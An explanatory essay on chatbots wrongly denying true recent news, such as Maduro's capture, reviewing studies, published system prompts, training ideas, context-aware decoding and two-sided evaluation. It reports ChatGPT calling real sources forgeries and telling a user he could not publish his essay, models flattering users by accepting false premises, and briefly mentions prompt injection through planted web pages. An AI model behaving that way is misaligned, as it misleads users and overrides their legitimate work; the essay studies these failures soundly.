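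ChatGPT's answers then changed from one question to the next. When asked whether the capture was the start of a US takeover, it replied "Not yet in the strict sense", without disputing the capture. When asked whether the capture was legal, it called the event fictitious and added that Trump was not the sitting president. It corrected itself only after the user pointed out the error. A patch for the Maduro question had evidently not fixed the wider problem, and ChatGPT could still reject a true event after finding news reports about it.

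WIRED and the Tow Center are partly judging different things. A model with a 2024 cutoff and no search can't be expected to have information about a raid in 2026, but a product with a search tool should do better. The Tow Center's case is strongest against Perplexity, which promises to take its content from the web in real time. OpenAI promised only that ChatGPT would "choose to search" depending on the question. Users can't see how ChatGPT makes that choice, so the Tow Center objects to making them responsible for anticipating its mistakes.

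CJR calls Perplexity's reply "technically accurate" because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", which is arguably too generous. The description was true, but the date applied only to his presidency. Perplexity also said, without any such qualification, that no US invasion had led to his capture.

Marcus argued more broadly that language models on their own are "inevitably stuck in the past" and unreliable on anything new, and that companies hide this with repeated, undisclosed human fixes. A model without search is stuck in the past, but Claude and Gemini both handled the news that morning, so a model with search can deal with at least some new events. Marcus's only evidence of such a fix is that ChatGPT's answer changed, which could equally have happened because it searched the second time.

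All three explanations concern why ChatGPT lacked the information, not why it denied the event instead of admitting the gap, as Claude did.

### Later tests of chatbots on the news

The Maduro denials had a precedent. The conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed in September 2025, and CBS News found a dozen posts from the next day in which Grok claimed he was still alive. Perplexity's bot on the social network X described the shooting as a "hypothetical scenario" and suggested that a White House statement about his death was fabricated. Perplexity told CBS that the bot lacked its latest improvements, and later removed it from X.

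*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how chatbots usually perform than these striking cases do. The researchers tested six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day, they asked every chatbot, with web search on, 150 multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reports in six languages.

Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% of the questions correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. Without search, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. With search on, these chatbots therefore usually found and accepted the day's news.

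Suzgun and colleagues also had three LLM judges classify the 1,497 errors. More than 70% came from finding no useful source or the wrong one. In 123 cases (8.2% of the errors and about 1% of all 12,600 answers), the chatbot had overridden the evidence it found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. Such cases made up 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors.

The 1% figure probably understates how often chatbots deny news in ordinary use. Every question included the date, and all five answer options assumed that the event had happened, so a chatbot had little opportunity to deny it. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell by 16 to 17 points, though this drop includes all kinds of errors, not just denials.

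The same study found that chatbots often accept false premises. To test this, the researchers altered a detail in questions about real US and Canadian news. One question attributed a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, though the BBC had attributed it to another organisation. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. WIRED's test could not have detected this problem, because a chatbot that never questioned its user would have passed it.

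Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also found that chatbots accepted false information more often than they rejected true information. In February 2026, it began asking Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about the claims it was checking. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, most of which involved accepting fake or wrongly captioned pictures and videos. But Gemini 3.1 Pro also dismissed real footage of a market fire as AI-generated. Grok correctly rejected a rumour that Britain had banned Mamdani, but wrongly added that he was not the mayor of New York.

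Full Fact mostly checks false claims, so the chatbots had few chances to reject a true one. OpenAI and Google also objected that the charity had used developer interfaces instead of the consumer products. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them.

The wording of a prompt can make a denial less likely. In March 2026, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on the Iran war* (2026) used a prompt about the reported death of Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei. The prompt gave the date, asked about the last 48 hours and requested sources, all cues to search. ChatGPT and Gemini both covered the death, but ChatGPT added details that were not in verified search results, and Gemini got the time of the strike wrong. Because WIRED's question had none of these cues, comparing the two tests does not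 show whether chatbots had improved since January.

Broader surveys of accuracy are little help here. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36% of chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error, but that figure does not separate denials of real events from claims about events that never happened.

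In April, more than three months after Maduro's capture, individual users were still reporting that chatbots denied it. *In That Howling Infinite* describes one such exchange, in which its writer gave ChatGPT a list of sources that included CNN, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress. The chatbot replied that such an event would have left a huge public record and that no such record existed. It suggested that the list was an AI-generated error or that the pages were forgeries. It was right that the capture would have left a huge record, but that record did exist, and a search would have found it.

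Earlier in the conversation, ChatGPT had described a better reply, which was to say that it was not aware of the event and that somebody would need to verify it. But it then immediately went back to insisting that there was no credible evidence.

### What a wrong denial does to people's beliefs

A false rejection does the most direct harm when the user believes it. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, a randomised experiment published in PNAS in 2024. They recruited 2,159 people to match the US population and showed them 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants judged each headline's accuracy, and others decided whether they would share it.

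The researchers had asked ChatGPT 3.5 about each headline and shown its reply to some of the participants. Of the 20 true headlines, it called three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. It did much better with the false ones, calling 18 false and remaining unsure about two.

The table compares 247 people who had to see ChatGPT's replies with 241 who saw only the headlines.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in the share of people who believed them |
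|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | 4 | Down 12.75 points |
| True | Unsure | 13 | No significant change |
| True | True | 3 | No significant change |
| False | False | 18 | No significant change |
| False | Unsure | 2 | Up 9.12 points |

For every eight people who read that a true headline was false, about one fewer believed it. The 95% confidence interval for this drop is 6.89 to 18.67 percentage points. The estimate comes from only four headlines, and a different four might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

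ChatGPT's correct verdicts did not make up for this. Discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones, fell by 4.5 points on average, but this change was not statistically significant. The two harmful effects in the table account for about 3.5 of those points, because the first applied to a fifth of the true headlines and the second to a tenth of the false ones.

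Fact-checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers collected the data about a year later. The human fact-checks also gave a definite verdict on every headline, while ChatGPT was unsure about most of the true ones.

DeVerna and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have done worse on true headlines because they were newer. They call this the "breaking news problem". Newer chatbots with search should mislabel fewer headlines, so the four errors out of 20 are out of date. The experiment's more lasting result is that some people believe a chatbot's wrong verdict, and search would not obviously change that.

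The result for the two uncertain verdicts complicates the usual advice that a chatbot should admit when it can't confirm something. ChatGPT typically replied that a claim was possible but that it had no information about it, and people who saw these replies believed the false headlines more. Some may have taken "possible" as mild support. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses the data and counts every uncertain reply as an error, which puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52%. However, only the outright wrong verdicts significantly reduced belief in true headlines.

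A detailed explanation might make a wrong denial more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which deliberately deceptive AI-written explanations lowered belief in true headlines and raised belief in false ones. People's ratings became 14 percentage points less accurate than without any feedback. The result may not apply to a chatbot's unintended mistakes, although ChatGPT's reply about Maduro had the same general form, with a false verdict followed by plausible reasons.

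S. Shyam Sundar, who studies how people respond to AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that people tend to see a machine as less biased than a stranger online. Someone who first heard of the raid that captured Maduro from an unknown account might therefore trust the chatbot's denial over the true post. News coverage of such a famous event would soon correct the error, but a denial about a local election or a minor product recall could mislead someone for much longer.

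### What happens when users see through it

Gurko knew who the mayor was, so ChatGPT could not mislead him on that point. But after the argument, he wrote that he no longer completely trusted ChatGPT, which he had used for two years, and would check its work with Claude. When he showed ChatGPT his finished essay about the incident, it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and told him he could not publish the piece.

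A user in this position may start to ignore the chatbot's correct warnings too, like an author who gives up on a citation checker after too many false alarms. Unlike the first harm, this one leads the user to believe too much instead of too little, but the same false rejection can cause either harm in different people.

The evidence for it is much weaker. Gurko's account shows that he lost trust, but not that he then accepted anything false. In DeVerna and colleagues' experiment, participants who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdicts were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline when they had chosen to see the correct verdict on it than when they had not. Many of them evidently disregarded a correct warning. But they may have made up their minds before looking, and the experiment did not test whether ChatGPT's earlier mistakes had made them distrust it.

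Users who stop trusting all of a chatbot's warnings would be overreacting, because the error mostly affects recent facts. In an invented example, a chatbot without search warns a user 100 times that something is false. Eighty warnings concern older facts, and 76 of them are right. The other 20 concern recent events, and only eight are right. A user who ignores every warning loses 84 correct ones to avoid 16 mistakes. A user who checks only the 20 about recent events catches 12 of the 16 mistakes and still benefits from the correct warnings. Checking only the warnings about recent events works whenever the errors are concentrated there.

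A chatbot's answer is harder to judge when search is available, because the user also needs to know whether the chatbot looked anything up and found the right page. Links are a useful sign that it searched, but they don't show that the answer is correct. In the study by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its replies but came fifth out of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and came third. To check an answer, the user has to open the linked page and read it.

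## Reducing false rejections without making models gullible

A chatbot that agreed with every user would never deny real news, but it would also accept every fabricated story. Developers therefore have to judge a fix by its effect on both errors, and they need a clear idea of the reply they want.

### What a good reply does

A model given an unfamiliar claim should state what its stored knowledge lacks and whether the passage of time could explain the gap. If it has a tool that could determine whether the claim is true, it should use the tool. It should call the claim false only when evidence contradicts it.

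Instead of denying that Harrow 5.0 exists, the programmer's chatbot could have given this reply, even without search:

> The latest version I know of is Harrow 4.2. My training data ends in January 2026 and your note is from August, so 5.0 may have come out in between. I can't look it up in this chat, but Harrow's download page will list 5.0 if it's out. According to the note, you need to rename your configuration file before you upgrade.

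The last sentence matters as much as the others because the programmer asked what to change in her setup. A model can use the note to answer her without saying the note is correct.

A model can accept one part of a document and reject another in the same reply. If the prices in the note did not add up, the model should point that out, but the error would be no reason to doubt the release.

How much a model should check a claim depends on what it will do with it. If a model summarizes a note and begins with "according to the note", the summary does little harm even if the note is forged. But an agent that is about to install software from a link in the note should check the official package registry first.

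Admitting uncertainty can also mislead people. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people believed false headlines more after ChatGPT had called them possible but unconfirmed. When asked about an anonymous rumour, the model should therefore say clearly that it has no information either way and tell the user where to check.

### What developers tell their models

Willison (2026) notes in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that Anthropic is the only major AI company to publish its chatbots' system prompts. The 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) says the model's knowledge is reliable up to the end of May 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to somebody from today.

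The same prompt has a rule for the situation in the Harrow example. Claude "neither confirms nor denies post-May 2026 claims it can't verify without search". For current office-holders, it should give its latest information, say that this may be out of date, and suggest a web search. It should mention the cutoff only when relevant, so that it doesn't attach a disclaimer to every answer.

Earlier prompts for Claude seem to have gone further. PromptLayer's *What we can learn from Anthropic's system prompt updates* describes a late-2024 rule against calling events unverified, alleged or inaccurate. A model following that rule could hardly have accused the programmer of pasting a hallucination, but it might also have hesitated to challenge a real hoax. The current rule lets Claude reject a claim once it has found evidence against it.

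The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company calls its "formal framework for model behavior", lists ways to limit the harm from a model's errors, such as expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to make their own decisions (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The distinction between false and unsupported premises is useful because a model should correct a false premise but can only report that it lacks support for an unsupported one.

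Anthropic's rule covers claims from after the cutoff and is given to the model in the conversation, whereas OpenAI's document describes intended behaviour across all of its models and products.

Neither text shows how often the models comply. OpenAI has measured how consistently its models follow the Model Spec as a whole, and the results were 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures do not measure how the models handle false premises separately, and part of the improvement is expected because the Model Spec changed after OpenAI trained the older models. Anthropic's rule also has a limited reach. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only the version for some chats with web search turned off, and updates to the system prompt do not apply to programs that other developers build on its models.

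### Why believing the context is no solution

A developer could stop most false rejections by training or instructing a model to believe whatever its context contains, but the model would then believe false information too. The programmer's note could be a forgery with a link to malicious software, or a colleague could have confused Harrow with another product. If the model found the note through search, an attacker could have planted it on a web page for models to read.

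A model that cannot check a note cannot distinguish a genuine one from a competent forgery. If it accepts every such note, it will be right only as often as the notes are accurate.

Sun and colleagues warn that models that follow their context blindly may be more open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Repetition may help the attacker even without a good argument. When the researchers repeated a passage, the remaining errors tended towards the answer that appeared most often, and they link this to security research in which repetition alone made attacks more effective.

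Models already readily accept false claims. Models tested in *FutureBench* usually adopted the answer planted in a false passage, and GPT-5 accepted most of the false premises in Suzgun and colleagues' news questions. Newer models may do better, but neither result supports making models more willing to accept claims in general.

Models also defer to users who supply no document. Sun and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models tended to confirm whatever position a user stated, a tendency that grew with model size and instruction tuning. A user who insists three times that Harrow 6.0 is out has given no more evidence than one who says it once. If a model changes its answer under that pressure, its agreement is weak evidence even when the claim is true.

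### Putting the date and recent facts in the system prompt

The easiest remedy is to tell the model the current date and its training cutoff. It can then work out, for example, that nine months have passed and that it should expect to have no record of a recent release. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found both dates in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. The current date appears once, a few lines from the end, which saves computing because the software can reuse its processing of the unchanged text before it.

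Including the current date in the prompt helps only to a limited extent, since a model can repeat the date correctly and still treat recent events as future ones. The stated training cutoff also has to be right, because one that is too early could lead a model to reject information it learned in training, as GPT-4o may have done with the meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping.

Developers can also list important recent facts in the prompt. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. Willison explains that the model would otherwise have denied this, because its training data ended too early and included Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, which has a later training cutoff. Willison's explanation comes from reading the two prompts rather than testing the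 model without the sentence, but it suggests how old news about a false claim can make a similar true claim look suspicious.

The Opus 5 prompt contains a more detailed notice that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and restored access on 1 July. Anthropic tells Claude that it knows of these events only from the notice and should not deny that they happened. It also warns that there may have been further developments, so that Claude does not assume the notice is up to date.

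Users can switch models partway through a conversation, so Claude may find earlier messages in which "it" gave a different name or cutoff. Another sentence in the prompt explains that those messages may still be accurate. Without this explanation, a model could reasonably take them for errors or a trick.

A list of facts covers only the events somebody thought to include, and it goes out of date. On 30 October, the Opus 5 prompt named Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and ten days later it named Fable 5.2. A developer who copied the first list into a product and never updated it would have given the model outdated information with the operator's authority behind it. Each added fact also takes up space in every conversation, although few users will ask about it. The approach suits a handful of facts that many people ask about and that a model is likely to deny, such as who is president,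 but it would not have helped with Harrow.

### Searching before denying

Search can help with facts that no developer anticipated, because it brings in evidence that does not depend on the model's weights. Whether it helps depends on what triggers the search. A model that decides whether to search based only on the question may judge the premise false and answer without searching.

Developers could require a model to search before it tells a user that a recent event did not happen or that a product does not exist. The model's confidence that the claim is false would then trigger a search instead of preventing one.

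Anthropic already uses a similar rule for another kind of denial. Willison reports that the prompt for Opus 4.7 lets Claude tell a user it lacks access to something only after it has searched its available tools and found nothing suitable. Anthropic evidently wanted to stop the model from denying abilities it had. The same reasoning would apply to a claim such as "there is no version 5.0".

Searching only when a reply denies something recent would also take fewer searches than searching every time. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 replies contain such a denial. The rule would add 20 searches, while always searching would add 1,000. Even if 15 of the 20 denials were correct, the product would have corrected five false ones, using four searches for each.

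A rule that triggers a search when the model denies a claim would miss silent corrections. If the model changes "5.0" to "4.2" in a script without comment, the reply contains no denial to trigger the search. A coding agent would need a separate check, such as querying the package registry before it changes any version number.

Search results can be wrong, incomplete or planted, and in the first minutes after an event there may be none. A model that finds nothing should say that it found no reports yet. If it concludes that the event didn't happen, it repeats the mistake of rejecting a claim because it was missing from its memory. A model may also still reject what it finds, as ChatGPT did with news reports of Maduro's capture. Developers should test both whether a model decides to search and how it answers afterward.

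### Stating which source decides

A user or developer can also tell the model which source to follow. The model should follow the release note when summarizing it, but should not let a pasted web page override what it has learned when answering a question about the boiling point of water.

Such instructions help only partly. Judges told to use only the reference still overruled it at times, and in the reading tasks of Sun and colleagues, models did worse under conflict no matter how strongly the researchers worded the instruction. An instruction that suits one task can also be wrong for another, since a chatbot told always to prefer documents will follow a forged one.

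More specific instructions may avoid some of this. The programmer's company could tell its chatbot to take version numbers and release dates from Harrow's official notes, and to point out any contradiction with arithmetic or long-settled facts. Anthropic's rule on song lyrics is similarly specific. Claude may reproduce lyrics first published before 1929, but the prompt for Fable 5.1, as quoted by Willison, tells it to judge a work's date by what it knows "rather than the person's say-so". That is sensible for a date almost a century old, which the user may have a motive to misstate, but it would be a poor rule for a product released last month. The same prompt treats such news differently.

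A document can be a reliable source of facts even if a model should not follow instructions in it. OpenAI ranks its own fundamental rules above developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI says it clarified in October 2025 that models may sometimes treat a tool's output as having implicit authority, if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. These rules determine whose instructions a model should follow. Harrow's release note has no authority to instruct the model, but it is still excellent evidence of the latest version.

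Anthropic addresses gullibility by warning Claude that users can add text claiming to come from the company. Claude should be cautious with such text, especially if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with its values. This caution is about what the text would make the model do, and an unexpected date or product name doesn't carry that risk by itself.

### Training on true surprises as well as false ones

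Kim and colleagues' experiments with small models suggest that training against misinformation may also make a model reject true information. If nearly all the surprising documents in the exercises are false, training rewards the model for rejecting surprising information.

Training on true surprising claims as well as false ones would keep a model from succeeding by rejecting anything surprising. One exercise might contain a real report of an unexpected resignation, and another a made-up report in the same style. In each exercise, the model would have a search tool and be rewarded for looking up the claim and following the evidence.

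The exercises also need cases where the model has no search tool or other evidence. It should then say that it cannot confirm either report. Training that rewarded it for accepting the true report and rejecting the false one would reward lucky guesses.

Developers can get suitable facts from news published between the collection of the pretraining text and post-training, because that news is new to the model. But a model trained on a news story may learn the story itself, so a fair test would have to use later events that were in none of the exercises.

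Some evidence suggests that models can learn the underlying judgement. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether more than 30 models declined to answer when a supplied document was defective. They conclude that this skill can be trained and that it improves separately from accuracy on ordinary questions. Larger models did no better, and neither did longer reasoning, so it would be unwise to wait for general progress to solve the problem. The study concerns defective documents, so it does not show that training on true news would reduce false rejections.

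Training takes more work than adding a line to a prompt, because people must verify the facts and create convincing false counterparts. It can also make a model too cautious. In Yue and Vance's experiment, a handful of wrong verdicts taught a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it could answer. Exercises that reward "cannot confirm" too generously could similarly teach a model to give that answer about recent news, even when a search would settle the matter.

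### Context-aware decoding

A different approach leaves the weights alone and changes how software chooses each word. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, call their method context-aware decoding. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and higher scores mean higher probabilities. The method computes the scores twice, once with the document in the context and once without it, and then combines them:

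adjusted score = (1 + *a*) × score with the document − *a* × score without it

The number *a* sets the strength of the adjustment. When *a* is zero, the model behaves as usual. As *a* rises, the method more strongly favours words that the document has made more likely and penalises words that the model would have chosen without the document.

Suppose the next word is Harrow's latest version number, and *a* is 1:

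| Word | Score with the release note | Score without it | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 (old fact) | 2 | 3 | 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 |
| 5.0 (new fact) | 1.5 | 0 | 2 × 1.5 − 0 = 3 |

The note moves the model towards 5.0, but not far enough, so without the adjustment the old fact still scores higher, at 2 to 1.5. With the adjustment, the new fact scores higher, at 3 to 1. If these were the only two options, the probability of "5.0" would rise from 38% to 88%. In this example, any value of *a* above 0.2 gives the new fact the higher score.

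Without further training, the method made summaries more faithful across several families of models, including OPT and LLaMA, all of which are now old. LLaMA gained 14.3% on measures of factuality. The method was particularly effective at overriding stored knowledge that contradicted the context.

The formula contains no term for whether the document is true. If the programmer had pasted a forged note about version 5.0, the scores could be the same, and the formula would favor the forgery by 3 to 1.

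The method could even make the model more likely to call the note fabricated. Suppose the model could begin its reply with "Fabricated", which scores 1 with the note present and −2 without it, since without a note there is nothing to call fabricated. The adjusted score would be 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, higher than that of either version number. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that the method is better suited to tasks that require extracting an answer than to open conversation about whether a document is genuine.

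Producing two sets of scores also takes roughly twice the computing, and ordinary users of a commercial chatbot have no access to the scores. Later methods are meant to limit the side effects. AdaCAD adapts the adjustment to how much the document conflicts with the model's knowledge, and *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to keep the method from worsening answers when the context is neutral. Neither solves the problem of forgeries, which are likely to conflict with stored knowledge as strongly as true news does.

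Sun and colleagues mention other ways to adjust the balance while a model is running, such as altering its attention heads or steering it with a second model. They argue for methods that adapt to the task, because always favoring either the context or memory will be wrong for some tasks.

### Measuring both errors

A developer who counts only users' complaints about denials could declare success after making a model accept every claim. In a fair test, testers pair each true report from after the cutoff with a false one they write on the same subject, in the same style and equally surprising. If only the false reports were strange, a model could score well by rejecting anything strange, and it would still deny events like Maduro's capture.

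Suppose two models each judge 100 true and 100 false claims, and every claim that they do not reject counts as accepted:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims rejected | 40 | 5 |
| False claims rejected | 90 | 30 |
| Difference | 50 points | 25 points |
| Errors per 1,000 claims, if half are true | 250 | 375 |
| Errors per 1,000 claims, if 90% are true | 370 | 115 |

Model B would annoy far fewer users because it rarely rejects true claims. But it also accepts 70 of the 100 false claims, and it is worse at distinguishing true claims from false ones. The difference between the rejection rates for false and true claims measures this ability, and it would be zero for a model that rejected everything or nothing.

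Which model is better depends on how many of users' claims are true, as well as on discrimination. If 90% are true, Model B makes fewer errors overall, because Model A's many false rejections outnumber the extra false claims it catches. With these numbers, Model A makes fewer errors only when less than about 63% of the claims are true. Comparing total errors also assumes that both kinds are equally harmful, but accepting a bogus security update could do more harm than doubting several real ones.

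Model A's advantage is that a developer may be able to raise its threshold for rejecting claims. It would then reject fewer true and false claims. Under the standard bell-curve model of such decisions, if Model A wrongly rejected only 5 true claims, as Model B does, it would still reject about 46 of the false ones, compared with 30 for Model B. Real models may not follow that curve, so developers should measure the result at several thresholds.

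Testers should also report "cannot confirm" answers as a third outcome, separately for true and false claims. Counting them as rejections would penalize honest uncertainty, and counting them as acceptances would hide a failure to warn.

Evaluators who need a single score can give 1 point for a correct verdict and 0 for "cannot confirm", and subtract *k* points for a wrong verdict. If a model's verdict has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). With *k* set to 3, that threshold is 75%. A model would then score best on average by answering "true" for an official notice with a 90% chance of being true and "cannot confirm" for an anonymous post with a 30% chance, because "false" would be right only 70% of the time.

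Testers should run the claims once without search and once with it. Without search, a model has little basis for telling the claims in each pair apart, so "cannot confirm" is usually the best reply to both, and a small difference between the rejection rates is acceptable. With search, the difference should grow and uncertain replies should become rarer. If they don't, the model is either failing to search or ignoring what it finds.

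Graders need to read the whole reply, because a rejection can be politely worded. "I can't confirm this, and there is no credible evidence that it happened" rejects the claim, and so does advice to keep using version 4.2 until somebody corrects the note. An LLM judge with an old training cutoff could make the same mistake it is grading, so it needs reliable reference answers, and people should check a sample of its verdicts.

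*RefusalBench* applies the two-sided principle to documents. Muhamed and colleagues altered answerable questions and their source texts in 176 ways, for example by removing a key fact, adding a contradiction, or asking about a company's non-existent "Mars division". Mild alterations left the question answerable, so refusing was an error. After more serious alterations, the model had to decline and choose the right reason from a list of six.

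With a single document, GPT-4o failed to decline in only 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so the first figure alone would be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model in the single-document setting, declined for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1%, and the highest score was 47.4%, from DeepSeek-R1.

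These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the scores combine two skills, declining correctly and giving the right reason. GPT-4o often detected a problem without identifying it, and chose the right category only 54.1% of the time. Identifying the problem is central to false rejection, because telling a user "the document does not say" is different from telling them "the premise is false". But *RefusalBench* tests flaws in documents, not news from after a model's cutoff. *FutureBench* covers both errors with such news, but it measures which answer a model gives, not whether the model calls the passage a fabrication.
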